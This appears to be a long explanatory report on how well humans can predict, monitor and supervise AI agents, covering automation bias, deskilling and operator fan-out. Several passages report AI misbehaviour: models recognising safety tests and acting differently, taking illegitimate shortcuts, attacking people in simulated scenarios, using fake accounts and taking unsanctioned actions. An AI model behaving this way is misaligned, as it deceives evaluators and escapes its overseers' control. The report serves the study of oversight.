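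Bansal and colleagues measure the *compatibility* of an update as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. In the drone example this is 85 out of 90, or about 94%. They found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed a method that penalises new errors, which usually means giving up some accuracy. Telling the operator about gravel would also help, but the company would first have to know about the problem.

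### Asking the machine

Operators can question a language-model agent in ordinary language, which they could not do with an autopilot. Endsley argues that this makes the agent's reliability harder to judge, because fluent language removes the cues people normally use, such as where a piece of information came from, how old it is and whether other data conflict with it. For example, an operator who sees a battery gauge flicker between 30 and 45 percent can tell that the reading is doubtful, but could not tell this from a message saying that drone 3 has enough charge to cross the river.

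Endsley supports this with a January 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. That result comes from a very early version of ChatGPT and doesn't indicate current error rates. The point about missing cues doesn't depend on it, and a system that is seldom wrong may give operators even less reason to look for cues.

Operators might also try to predict an agent's actions by asking it how it understands a situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the AISI evaluation in simulation and compared what the model said with what it did. Mythos 5 often attacked people in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. An agent's correct description of a risk is therefore weak evidence that it will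 avoid the risk.

### Predicting lunar landings

These are reasons to expect people to predict trained components less well than they predict each other. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, tested this with a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land between two flags on the moon.

In June 2022, Kandul and colleagues had 119 students in Zurich each play 30 practice rounds of a landing game. The students then watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by a neural network and 20 by a human player. Each recording stopped after 50 to 75% of the attempt, and the students guessed whether it would succeed. They earned money for correct guesses but were not told the right answers during the task. Only some of them knew whether the AI or the human was flying. The recordings were chosen so that the AI and the human succeeded equally often, so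 neither was easier to predict merely because it was more reliable.

| Share of correct guesses | AI successes | AI failures | Human successes | Human failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant knew who was flying | 61.6% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 65.9% |
| Participant did not know | 58.6% | 57.5% | 65.6% | 66.2% |

Participants predicted the human better than the AI in every comparison. The gap appeared whether or not they knew who was flying, so the label "AI" can't explain it. Kandul and colleagues attribute it to the way the AI flew. Human players usually tried to steady the ship over the centre and bring it down. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground into place, a method it had learned through trial and error. Halfway through, a successful AI landing could look like a failure to someone who expected a human approach.

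The landing succeeded in 60% of the recordings, so a person who always answered "success" would have been right 60% of the time. With successes and failures weighted in that proportion, participants who knew who was flying were right on about 59% of the AI's landings and 68% of the human's. For the AI, they scored no better after watching more than half of each landing than they would have by always answering "success". Watching did let them identify about half of the failures, all of which they would have missed by always answering "success".

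Participants did not notice that they predicted the AI less accurately than the human. When asked how many guesses they had got right, they gave about the same number for both. Their estimates were close to the truth for the AI and slightly too low for the human, so they were not overconfident in general. The better players did show overconfidence. A participant who landed 10 percentage points more of their own practice rounds rated their predictions about 2 points higher, but predicted no better.

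That result seems to count against training operators in a task to help them predict a machine doing it. However, participants landed only 10.5% of their own practice rounds on average, and most never landed once, so the study included few skilled people. It was also limited to students, one game and a small network that flew in one particular style. Participants got no feedback while making their predictions, whereas a drone operator sees every day how flights end. Kandul and colleagues cite earlier work in which people predicted image-recognition systems well but struggled with AI players in strategy games, so the size of the gap probably depends on the task.

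The experiment also measured only prediction, and participants could not take over a landing. Kandul and colleagues say that their findings do not imply that people should replace AI systems. A company might reasonably accept less predictability from an AI that flies better than a person.

### What past behaviour can guarantee

Feedback would probably have helped the students, but some things can't be predicted even from an unlimited record of past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out exactly what an observer who has seen an AI agent's decisions in one environment can conclude about its decisions when the environment changes.

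They assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal model of causes and effects, and that it picks whichever decision is best according to that model. They also assume the agent is *grounded*, meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the old environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions there and what follows, but not its model. The agent is *weakly predictable* in the new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

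Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects the result. In the old environment, 40% of patients have normal blood pressure. All of them do well on B, and half do well on A. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal. Which treatment will it choose?

The observer can't rule out either treatment, although B looks like the obvious answer. The other 60% of patients never had normal blood pressure before, so the record doesn't show what the AI's model predicts for them. If the model predicts that with normal blood pressure they would all do well on B and none would on A, then B succeeds in $0.4 + 0.6 = 1$ of cases and A in 0.2. If it predicts the reverse, B succeeds in 0.4 and A in $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$. Both models fit everything the observer has seen, so B's advantage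 in the AI's model could be anything from $-0.4$ to $0.8$.

Write $p$ for the share of patients who already had normal blood pressure, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the shares of all patients who had normal blood pressure and did well on A and on B. If the treatment does not affect blood pressure and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out A exactly when

$$s_B - s_A > 1 - p.$$

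The left side is B's proven advantage, and the right side is the share of patients about whom the record has no information. Here the left side is $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$, much less than the 0.6 on the right. If more than two thirds of the old patients had had normal blood pressure, and B had still always worked and A half the time, the observer could have ruled out A. Past behaviour is thus a good guide to new conditions that were already common in the old environment.

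Prediction is even harder if the observer knows that something has changed but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then cannot rule out a single decision, however long the record is. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, and so can data about the new one. Weaker assumptions widen them. If the medical AI's model is only roughly right about the old environment, B's possible advantage ranges from about $-0.55$ to $0.88$. If the AI pursues a goal of its own and nobody knows how that goal relates to patients' health, the record supports no conclusion.

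These theorems cover only what an observer can know for certain. An observer who can't rule out A may still be wise to bet on B, because training may rarely produce the kind of model that would lead the AI to choose A. The theorems also leave out anything engineers may know about the component's internals. The argument applies to people too, since the same record wouldn't settle what a human doctor would choose. People presumably predict doctors better than the record alone would allow because they can assume a lot about how another person thinks. The lunar landings suggest what happens when those assumptions fail.

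The theorems also assume that the observer has read the record correctly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Some raters believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. They were wrong about what the machine had already done, which is a separate problem from predicting what it would do next.

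### Tests that models recognise

Developers try to get around these limits by testing a model in many environments before release, but the model may be able to tell a test from real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

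A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic published much more about how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests than about how this changes its behaviour. That effect is harder to measure because the model suspected a test in 96% of cases, which leaves researchers only four cases in every hundred to compare with the rest.

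Direct evidence on the effect is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect on performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

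An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) seems at first to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's findings. On a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, chosen because it seemed most telling. The result may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's findings better than it appears to, because the added line reveals roughly what the test measures as well as that it is a test.

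So a test can mislead in either direction. Hsu and Arnesen's tests made models look less safe than they were in use, and the line peralice added made a model look more honest than it was without the line. This matters when a new model does well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in reruns of the AISI incident. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from better training, but it may not if the models recognised the test. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use, which should at least show how inaccurate its own tests are.

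### Whether better AI is easier to predict

One could reply that prediction will get easier as AI improves. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict the result. Similarly, an operator who knows that a drone nearly always arrives may not need to know why it turned east.

How well an operator predicts depends on what they need to predict. Suppose 95% of flights succeed. An operator who always predicts success is right 95% of the time but catches no failures. A second operator tries to spot trouble, and correctly flags 60% of the failures but also wrongly flags 10% of the good flights. Over 1,000 flights, the second operator catches 30 of the 50 failures, raises 95 false alarms, and is right 88.5% of the time. This operator is less accurate overall, but is the only one of the two who can prevent a crash.

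As the drones become more reliable, the operator's alarms become less trustworthy. If 99% of 1,000 flights succeed and the operator is as perceptive as before, they will catch six of the ten failures and raise 99 false alarms. Fewer than 6% of their alarms are now correct, down from 24%, even though the company has far fewer crashes than it did. Operators of more reliable automation are also less likely to be ready to take over, which Endsley calls the automation conundrum.

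Predicting how often drones will fail is a different skill from predicting which flight will fail. A company needs the failure rate to decide how many spare drones to buy, and better AI makes that rate easier to predict. But to intervene, an operator needs to know which flight is about to fail.

Even a measured rate holds only for similar conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts that found the four break-ins from the company's cybersecurity tests and no others as serious, a rate of less than one in a hundred million. But the first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts, so most gave the model little chance to break into anything. In AISI's evaluation, which ran with internet access and without Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned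 actions in 21% of runs. An operator who used the transcript rate to predict that figure would have underestimated it by a factor of many millions.

None of these forecasts requires an explanation of how the AI works. Kandul and colleagues distinguish predictability from *explainability*, a more general understanding of how a system functions, which may or may not help anyone predict it. A pilot who knows exactly what hold mode does can still be surprised if they don't know it is active. Explanations can improve an operator's mental model, but operators can also make predictions without them. If the records show that the vision model makes most of its mistakes at dusk, the operator can watch dusk landings closely without knowing why dusk is difficult.

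## What monitoring does to operators' awareness, judgement and skill

Watching every dusk landing closely is hard because nearly all of them go well. Human-factors researchers have argued since the 1980s that supervising a reliable machine weakens the abilities people need to supervise it. Because the person only watches, their attention drifts and they lose track of the process. Over months or years, they also lose the skill to run it themselves. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

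### Bainbridge's ironies

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued, mostly with examples from process plants, that automation makes the operator's remaining tasks harder. Designers often automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable. They then leave operators whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

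Operators need practised manual skills to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over, so they need more skill than usual. They also can't easily tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

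It also requires up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who responds to an alarm doesn't have that time. When drone 2 hovers over a courtyard and requests a pilot, the operator has to act on what they can learn in a few seconds.

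Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She based this on experiments by Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped after the first half hour, but they still caught most of the jumps, so Bainbridge went too far in calling it "humanly impossible" to monitor for unlikely faults. People who approve one request after another from an AI agent tire in a related way. Alarms can reduce how much operators have to watch, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

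Even a tireless operator would have trouble checking a computer's decisions. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, then asks a person to check them. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

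Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the skills that automated plants still relied on in 1983, when the people monitoring them had once run them by hand. The same could happen at a drone company whose first supervisors were pilots and whose later ones have only watched the agent fly. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

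### The out-of-the-loop problem

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies rather than testing the whole chain in an experiment. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of it. They gave people a navigation task with different amounts of help from an *expert system*, an early kind of AI built from written rules. Some participants decided alone, some received recommendations, some had to approve or veto the system's choice, and some only watched it work. The system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves.

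Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a machine pick a route can look at the display without working out what it means for each option, which they would have to do if they were picking the route themselves.

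A delay after a failure reduces controllability even if the operator eventually makes a good decision, because the time to act is limited. Ten extra seconds hardly matter to a driver planning a journey, but a drone could lose its last safe landing site in that time.

Endsley later summarised about 30 years of such research in the automation conundrum, which holds that operators become less aware and less ready to take over as automation increases or becomes more reliable. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, "more automation" covers more functions, longer periods of use, greater independence and longer sequences of tasks. An AI agent that coordinates a fleet all day increases automation in all four ways.

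The conundrum is about the operator's readiness and does not imply that better automation makes overall results worse. It is also a generalisation with exceptions. For example, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that earlier studies disagreed about whether drivers look away from the road more, as one would expect, when they supervise a car that steers and controls its own speed. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, but others did not. The studies were just as divided on whether the automation changed drivers' mental workload.

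### Not noticing that awareness is poor

An operator who realises they have lost track of the situation can slow the drones down, check the map and ask the agent for its current plan. Endsley argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that people behave this way when they believe their awareness is poor, but that they are bad at telling when it is.

In a meta-analysis of 37 studies, Endsley found a very poor correlation between people's ratings of their own situation awareness and objective measures of it. Researchers commonly measure awareness objectively by pausing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking factual questions, such as how high a particular drone was flying. One reason for the mismatch is that people don't know what information they are missing. A drone operator who has overlooked a new crane, for example, doesn't realise they have missed anything. Another reason is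 that most lapses of awareness do no harm, so the operator never learns about them.

In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley also cites, 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency, 21% reported relying on it too much, and 15% reported mind-wandering and tired driving. These answers are compatible if, as Endsley suggests, Autopilot improves awareness at some moments, by freeing the driver to look around, and reduces it at others. Awareness then varies more, and a driver who can't tell the difference won't know when to pay more attention.

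If people judge their own awareness badly, though, neither the 46% nor the 45% is good evidence of how Autopilot affected drivers' awareness. The survey mainly shows that drivers can know the risks of automation in general and still believe their own awareness has improved. A company that wants to know whether its drone operators are keeping up should therefore test them rather than rely on their own assessments.

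### The lumberjack effect

Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who studies attention, called the wider pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

The experiments measured different things, so the researchers converted each result into a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, then averaged the correlations. Tau is $+1$ if an outcome rose with every increase in automation, $-1$ if it fell every time and $0$ if there was no consistent trend.

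| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |

Three of these averages were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the one for workload narrowly missed it. The researchers concluded that designers face a direct trade-off, because a degree of automation that suits routine performance and workload cannot also protect awareness and manual skill.

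The harms seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. If so, a vision model that highlights five possible landing spots is less likely to reduce the operator's awareness than one that picks a spot.

The averages combine conflicting results. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that more automation made it worse, and four found no effect or an improvement. Endsley's own results were also mixed. The 1995 navigation experiment strongly supported the trade-off. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which Endsley wrote with David Kaber, tested 30 people on a different task. According to the meta-analysis, awareness in that study tended to rise with more automation, and performance after a failure showed almost no trend.

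Tau also measures only how consistent a trend is. An experiment in which people reacted one second later with each increase in automation counts the same as one in which they crashed more often with each increase. The meta-analysis therefore supports the idea that people perform worse when automation fails if more of the task was automated, but it contains no estimate of how much worse.

### Nuclear operators, controllers and pilots

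Most participants in these experiments were students with a few hours' training. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. They compared those four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear power-plant operators, who worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator (one that reproduces a whole control room). The values below are again Kendall's tau.

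| Participants | Performance while automation worked | Performance after breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their speciality | −0.82 | no result | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic task | 0 | no result | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | no result | no result |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | no result | +1 |

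The nuclear operators used four levels of automation for carrying out procedures. More automation had no consistent effect on their performance or workload, but it improved their situation awareness. The improvement was large, with the level of automation accounting for about 30% of the variation that remained after setting other factors aside. Adding this experiment to the 11 in the meta-analysis would shrink the average for awareness from −0.29 to about −0.19.

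Professionals might differ from students because they already have detailed mental models and work in crews. If software carries out the steps of a procedure, an experienced operator may use the spare time to look at the rest of the plant, whereas a student may not know what else to look at. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where "DOA" stands for degree of automation. They argued that the nuclear experiment used an unsuitable kind of automation, measured awareness inappropriately and may have been too small to detect an effect. They also thought the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect.

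The table supports only part of this reply, because the effect mainly concerns failures and only the study of air traffic controllers has an entry for performance after a breakdown. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder's study of pilots provides some evidence against the reply. Pilots who had an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft performed better than unaided pilots when the aid was accurate and worse when it was wrong. Onnasch and colleagues cite this study as support for the trade-off, but it has no entry in the breakdown column because they counted only cases where the automation stopped and people had to do the whole task by hand.

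Skraaning and Jamieson have since argued, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), that laboratory studies define failure too simply, and that trouble in real plants often arises from how automatic systems interact with each other and with the crew. A drone fleet is more like the plants they describe than the laboratory studies, since its agent is more likely to continue with a bad plan than to switch itself off.

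The trade-off is thus fairly well supported for people who are new to a simple task but unresolved for experienced crews. Researchers don't always make that distinction. In a paper about industrial systems, for example, Johnson (2025) cites the meta-analysis as showing "clear trade-offs", although Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it applies to such systems.

### Automation bias

An alert operator can still fail to correct a machine because its advice has changed their judgement. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of *commission*, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of *omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

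Many industries introduced decision aids with the explicit goal of reducing human error, according to *Automation*, a report in NASA's archive with the subtitle "Decision Aid or Decision Maker?". Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how such an aid affects errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, and half of them had an aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though they knew that the gauges were always right.

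The participants were again students, and the task was easy enough that the aid had little to add. On a hard task, an aid that people follow too readily might still improve their results. The experiment still shows that people can fail to use information that is available to them.

People's habit of starting from the AI's recommendation, known as *anchoring*, weakens the main argument for having a second check, which is that two independent judges seldom make the same mistake. Suppose that the fault-diagnosis model is wrong on 5% of flights, and that an operator who judged alone would be wrong on 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.5\%$ of flights. Now suppose that the operator simply adopts the model's answer 40% of the time. Both are then wrong on

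$$0.05 \times (0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.10) = 2.3\%$$

of flights, more than four times as many. The operator knows as much about motors as before, but their judgement now depends partly on the judgement it is supposed to check.

### A false intelligence report

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to act on it, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) relays CNN's finding that an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest.

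The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds, from CNN's account, that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Two of CNN's sources described armed personnel preparing to board the ship, and two described military aircraft already in the air. The military learned of the mistake before the operation began. One source called the report "entirely false" and thought it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the cargo was.

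Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, sees the case as a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible but goes beyond the known facts. Keating acknowledges that CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how the error came to light. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot too much, or may have had no practical way to check its answer.

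Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data comes from or tell colleagues how uncertain it is. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

The people who planned the boarding were even further from the source. They were reacting to an intelligence report rather than a chatbot's answer, so even officers who distrusted chatbots may have had no reason to be suspicious. Although people were involved at every stage, the false claim got past several of them before the military stopped the operation in time. The case shows weak checking early on and a successful intervention later, but one incident can't establish how often either happens.

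Keating also points to reporting by *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying members of Hamas as targets. Early in the Gaza war, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, despite evidence that it was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. This failing differs from the analyst's because the problem was known and people approved the targets anyway. Time pressure and orders could lead someone to do the same without particularly trusting the machine.

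### When a person and an AI do better together

If people often follow bad advice and sometimes reject good advice, a person working with an AI may do worse than the AI alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone examined this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed the same task.

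On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI usually improved people's performance, but the two together often did no better than the AI alone.

In the experiments, the combination of people and AI did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

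| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Participants who could barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, for example, had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. Human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the two alone on tasks where people chose between options. They did relatively better on tasks where people created something, such as text or images, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

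The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI systems now outperform people on many more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, the unfavourable case has become more common. Bainbridge asked why a person should overrule a better decision-maker, and the pattern would suggest that on average they shouldn't.

However, an average over all cases doesn't show whether a drone company still needs its operator. The operator may be worse than the agent at assigning parcels on a normal day but still be the only one who knows that a school has moved its sports day to the park. The experiments also set the goal in advance, so they could not measure an operator's ability to change it.

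### Skill after routine use of AI

*Deskilling* is the loss of skill through lack of practice. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors measure their performance by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

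*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports results from four centres in Poland that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards, the doctors used AI for some examinations and not for others. In examinations done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before the system was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. All 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

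The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The patients before and after were different people, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had recorded, such as age and sex. The number of examinations at the centres, including those done with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and hurried or tired doctors may find fewer growths.

In the study's later period, examinations with AI also had a lower detection rate (25.3%) than doctors had achieved before they had any AI (28.4%). Randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection. So either the patients or the working conditions had changed, which would weaken the case for deskilling, or the doctors had declined so much that the AI could not make up for it.

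Three months is also a short time for someone with thousands of examinations behind them to lose a skill. A change of habit seems more likely. For example, the doctors may have begun to wait for the AI's marker and so searched the screen less actively without it. Such a habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill needs retraining. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to tell the two apart.

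A 2026 experiment provides stronger evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant, but they did not finish significantly faster. On a later quiz without AI, they averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers most need to supervise an AI.

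Participants who asked the assistant to explain things scored better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose their own approach, so the first group may simply have been more interested in learning. The experiment tested knowledge straight after a short session, so it can't show what happens over a career. Its results fit Bainbridge's worry about the next generation better than the idea that veterans lose their skills, since the programmers had no earlier skill with the library to lose. Regular practice without AI may help with both problems.

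### Fewer errors and fewer catches

An operator's decline may not matter if the AI has improved by more than enough to make up for it. Write $e$ for the share of flights on which the AI makes an error, $c$ for the share of errors the operator catches, and $h$ for the average harm from an error that nobody catches. The expected harm per flight is then

$$e\,(1-c)\,h.$$

Suppose a new model cuts the drone fleet's error rate from 1% to 0.1% of flights, but the share of errors the operator catches falls from 90% to 50%. Uncaught errors then fall from 0.1% of flights ($1\% \times 0.1$) to 0.05% ($0.1\% \times 0.5$).

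| Per 10,000 flights | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 10 |
| Caught by the operator | 90 | 5 |
| Uncaught | 10 | 5 |
| Harm if each uncaught error does equal harm | 10 | 5 |
| Harm if each uncaught error is three times as bad with the new model | 10 | 15 |

If an uncaught error does as much harm as before, expected harm halves even though the operator is much less effective. Even if the operator caught none of the new model's ten errors, the fleet would be no worse off than with the old model, when ten errors also went uncaught. But if each uncaught error is three times as harmful, expected harm is half again as high as with the old model, and the operator would have to catch at least two thirds of the errors to prevent any increase.

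A falling catch rate is a realistic assumption even if the operator never gets bored or loses skill. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target object in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They gave up the search sooner simply because targets were rare. The new model also gives the drone operator less practice, since they now catch five errors in 10,000 flights instead of 90.

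The threefold increase in harm is only an illustration, and no study cited here measured it. There are reasons to expect some increase. A better model handles the ordinary problems, so its remaining errors may occur in unusual conditions that nobody is prepared for. An operator who is out of the loop may take longer to notice an error, and a company that trusts its drones may fly them lower over busier streets. But harm per error could also fall, for instance if the new model tends to hover in place when it fails, whereas the old one flew into things.

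The company will be able to see a drop from 100 errors to ten in its records within the first 10,000 flights. It will take much longer to learn whether the uncaught errors have become three times as harmful, because only about five will occur in that period. If most of the harm comes from an occasional crash into a crowd, finding out may take many years of flying.

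## Why supervision fails to keep up with fast and numerous AI agents

An operator supervising six drones can deal with only one at a time while the other five keep flying. The operator can catch an error only by turning to the affected drone in time, which depends on how many drones there are as well as on attention and skill.

### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of machines that one person can run effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a machine keeps working acceptably when nobody attends to it. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to standard. Each machine takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time, so the number of machines that fit is

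$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

If a drone can fly unattended for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can manage, is $10/2 + 1 = 6$. The operator spends two minutes in every twelve on each drone, so the company's staffing of one operator for six drones looks exactly right.

This leaves out the time a drone spends waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a waiting time, WT:

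$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

If three minutes pass before the operator notices the drone and is ready to help it, fan-out falls to $10/(2+3) + 1 = 3$. The formula treats the wait as time the operator can't spend on other drones. That is accurate if the operator spends the three minutes working out what has happened to this drone, but it underestimates fan-out if one drone's wait overlaps with another's.

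Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people, most with some flying experience, each supervise four simulated military drones. A drone waited 35 seconds on average while the operator finished with another one, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't realised it needed attention. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67%, depending on how much the software did. The 36% cut was for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In another version, the software pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, and operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

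Fan-out also depends on what the operator believes. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can operate alone from how long the person thinks it can, and finds that both commonly used formulas overestimate fan-out. The wider the gap between belief and reality, the fewer robots a person manages. An operator who thinks the drones need checking every four minutes can run only $4/2 + 1 = 3$ of them, even if they could fly safely alone for ten minutes.

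### When several drones need help at once

The formula uses averages and assumes identical machines that run into trouble independently. At a fan-out of six, the operator is busy every minute of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that threshold, four drones would be reasonable (67% busy) and five too many (83%).

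Even four drones may be too many if they fail together. If a fault in the shared routing model stops all six drones at once, each can hover for seven minutes. An operator who rescues them one at a time, taking two minutes each, saves three, and the other three run out of power. With only four drones, the operator would still lose one. If such a fault happens once a year, the average neglect time hardly changes, so the formula still gives six.

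### Longer runs take longer to review

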